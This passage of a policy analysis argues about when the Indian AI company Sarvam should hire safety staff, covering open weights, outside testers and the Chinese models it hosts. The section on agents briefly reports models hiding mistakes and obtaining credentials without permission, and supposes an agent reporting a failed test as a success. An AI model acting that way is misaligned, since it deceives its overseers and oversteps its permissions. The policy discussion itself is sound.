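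The argument from released weights (a model's parameters) is more specific to builders. Sarvam publishes its 105B model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and reuse it. Sarvam has since moved its own service to a newer version, Sarvam-105B-1711, without customers having to do anything, and has withdrawn Sarvam-M from the service. But it can't update or delete copies already downloaded. In November it released another open model, which makes decisions for businesses and can run on their own computers, according to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026). If Sarvam finds a serious fault in that model, it can only ask users to install a repaired version.

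Safety training does little to stop a determined criminal who has a model's weights, because he can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. He could also download a better foreign model. Releasing Sarvam 105B therefore probably adds little to the world's supply of dangerous AI. But most people who download a model aren't criminals, and few of them will retrain it. A clinic that installs one gets whatever safety training the builder gave it. If a future model did have dangerous abilities, Sarvam would have to find out before releasing it, because it couldn't take the weights back afterwards.

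Supporters of early hiring also say that safety staff take years to train. We found no measurements of this, and the time must vary a lot by job. An engineer who already works on post-training could learn to run refusal tests in weeks, while learning to lead a safety team takes much longer. Sarvam went from adapting a French model to launching its own 105B model in nine months. At that pace, if a safety lead needs two years of experience, a company that waits to hire one until its models are dangerous could train two or three more models before the new lead is ready.

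When India wanted engineers who could train large models, it paid builders to start with models below the frontier, partly so that they could learn. The same reasoning applies to safety, and one or two people would be enough to start. Sarvam could instead wait and recruit an experienced person from abroad when it needs one, which might work but would be expensive.

### Sharing testers or buying tests

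A builder can get its models tested without employing testers. Kulkarni wants India to build the institutional capacity to assess frontier models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. A central institute could assess Indian models too. It could hire one group of native readers to compare all the builders' models on the same prompts. This would especially suit smaller companies such as Genloop, whose very small models might not create enough safety work for a full-time post.

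The IndiaAI Safety Institute, the obvious candidate to test builders' models, appears to have no director or researchers yet. Builders could turn to private firms in the meantime, but there may not be many good ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write that India has neither a mature security standard for companies that run AI models nor a well-developed domestic market in products that check them. They are writing about security, but it would probably be at least as hard to find someone to test a model for caste abuse in 22 languages.

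Even excellent outside testers leave some work for a company's own staff. They can tell Sarvam that its model explains how to forge a ration card when asked in Bhojpuri, but somebody at Sarvam has to find out why, write new training examples and check that the fix hasn't made the model refuse ordinary questions about ration cards. Outsiders also need to know when to test again. After the change to Sarvam-105B-1711, customers use the same model name as before but get different weights, so earlier test results can easily be out of date. Somebody inside the company should repeat the important tests before such a change.

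Padmanabhuni would give the power to stop a launch to an independent regulator, which could demand tests, order repairs and delay the release of high-risk or frontier systems. A regulator is better placed than an employee to refuse a company's founders. But it would see only the models that reach it, usually late in their development, when changes are harder to make. An employee could raise a problem halfway through training.

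A builder that buys its tests still needs someone who can specify them, understand the results and get the engineers to act. This could be part of someone's job at a small builder, but at a company as busy as Sarvam it would easily be a full-time job.

Sarvam also has a commercial reason to employ such a person. According to Sarvam AI's *Custom models trained on your data*, the company sells custom training in which clients define the model's tone and "refusal policies", and it promises to evaluate the result against each requirement. Sarvam therefore needs people who can measure refusals for clients, and they could do the same for its public models.

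### The foreign models that Sarvam hosts

In mid-November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for businesses on GPUs in India. Six of its eight launch models were Chinese, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, and only one was Sarvam's own (Bordoloi, 2026, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*). Many Indians objected online that a company with state support for building Indian models was selling Chinese ones.

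Sarvam's founders defended offering Chinese AI models in an interview with Bloomberg, carried in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Pratyush Kumar said that selling access brings in money for building models. Vivek Raghavan said that private investors had paid for all the chips and that users' data would stay in India. The government also treated the commercial service as separate from the Mission's support and denied that Sarvam had misused that support, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). If the service is separate, any safety conditions in Sarvam's agreement with the Mission probably don't cover the models that Sarvam only hosts.

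The published interview covers money, chips and data but not who tests the foreign models. Sarvam AI addressed this in its technical documentation, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, while the service was still in beta. The company says it handles access, billing, rate limits and availability but "does not tune or evaluate this model", and it describes output quality as a property "of the model itself".

That answer is clear, but it covers only one model at one time. Sarvam now offers a newer version, and its documentation for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 no longer includes the statement. The only limitation it lists is that the model's reasoning and final answer share one length limit. Sarvam may have begun to evaluate the model, or may just have shortened the page. It would have had good reason to advertise any safety tests it had run during the backlash.

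Sarvam also warned beta users that the foreign models were "not tuned for Indian languages". For Indian-language work, it advised them to use its own models, which were "trained and evaluated for it" (*Open-Source Models*). The warning was honest and useful to developers, but it does little to protect a customer who types in Hindi to a shop's chatbot without knowing which model it uses.

The service also makes India's distance from the frontier less relevant. During the beta, Sarvam recommended its own 105B model for the highest-quality reasoning and for agents. Its current catalogue, *Open-Weight Models*, recommends Z.AI's GLM-5.3 for coding and agents, and any customer with an ordinary access key can use that model. So Sarvam now sells a model that it considers better than its own for some of the riskier uses. A safety policy that covered only the models Sarvam trains would not apply to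 GLM-5.3.

If a Pune lender builds a loan assistant on GLM-5.3, each company involved can give a reason for leaving the tests to another. Z.AI trained the model but may never learn that the lender exists, Sarvam runs it but didn't make it, and the lender chose it but may have nobody who knows how to test a language model. Under Mangalwedhe's scheme, the legal duty would probably fall on the lender, which is fair, since it decides who gets a loan. But Sarvam could run general tests once on behalf of all its customers, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests in Marathi, and publish the results.

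Sarvam could also act on what it found more easily in this service than in weights it has released. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) says the service reads the whole prompt, including any earlier conversation, and then generates the answer one token at a time. A safety filter could block a harmful request before the model reads it, or check the answer before the user sees it. Sarvam could also remove a bad model from the service. It doesn't mention safety filters in its catalogue or on its DeepSeek page, though it may have some.

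The main objection is that this would hold Sarvam to a higher standard than its competitors. Bordoloi compares Token Factory with Together AI, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter, foreign services that also give access to other companies' models. Customers can download the same models and run them without any filter, and some will if a filter blocks their legitimate work. These are good reasons to keep the filters light and let business customers adjust them, but not to skip testing, which doesn't burden customers.

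Sarvam can probably afford it. The company says it processes over 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. Suppose nine-tenths are repeated text, which Sarvam bills at ₹0.25 per million tokens, and the rest are new input at ₹14 per million. Ignoring the more expensive output, the daily revenue at list prices would be

405,000 × ₹0.25 + 45,000 × ₹14 ≈ ₹7.3 lakh.

About four days of this revenue would pay the ₹30 lakh specialist for a year. Sarvam also has to pay for chips and electricity from it, and large customers may get discounts, but one salary is a small expense for a business this size.

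### Three needs that call for different people

Much of the disagreement comes from treating content safety, security and alignment research as one thing, when the arguments for and against hiring don't apply equally to all three.

| Need | Does being behind the frontier reduce it? | Who else could do the work? | What is left for the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety for Indian users | Hardly | A central institute or testing firm could run tests | Retraining, and checks before each release |
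| Security of deployed systems | Partly | The organisation that runs the system | Protecting its own servers, and making models harder to trick |
| Alignment research | Yes, for now | Universities and foreign laboratories | Studying its own training runs |

The case for a dedicated post now is strongest in content safety. The models already have large numbers of users, many of the harms are specific to India, and foreign companies have little reason to fix them. Weaker models may need more of this work because they are more likely to misinterpret a medical question.

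Security is different because attackers target systems whether or not they are at the frontier. Kumar made a version of this argument in September in Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*, saying of AI in the hands of rogue users, "This is a weapon system now." He concluded that India needs its own defences and should speed up its AI work. His argument supports hiring people to defend networks, but it has little bearing on whether a model gives bad advice to an honest user.

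Keeping data in India, which Raghavan stresses, only partly secures it. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that sell prompts and answers stolen from companies that run AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 per terabyte. The data can include passwords for software accounts and details of banks' internal networks. They don't accuse Sarvam of losing any data, but thieves can steal from a server in Chennai as well as one in California, so customers rely on Sarvam's security staff. The two security posts Sarvam advertised in 2026 would meet part of this need.

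Security and alignment problems overlap in AI agents. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, including hiding mistakes and obtaining credentials without permission. The Indian officials said that agents acting beyond their tasks already fall under the duty to report cyber incidents. The ministry can tighten that duty quickly, but a company can report only what it notices. A security engineer might well catch an agent using a stolen password, but would be less likely to catch one that reports a failed test as a success.

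The case for waiting to hire is strongest for alignment research. Frontier companies and universities publish many of their methods, and Indian academics can study Sarvam's open models without working at the company. An extra researcher at Sarvam would probably help its users more by improving refusals in Kannada than by working on the long-term control of systems the company can't yet build. One content-safety specialist could also follow the alignment literature and tell the team when a result applies to its models.

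Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model is a reason not to wait too long to hire safety staff. If Sarvam trains the model to work as an agent on cybersecurity tasks, someone who can check whether it stays within its instructions should be on staff before training begins. Sarvam could also decide in advance which results in cybersecurity or biology would lead it to keep the weights private.
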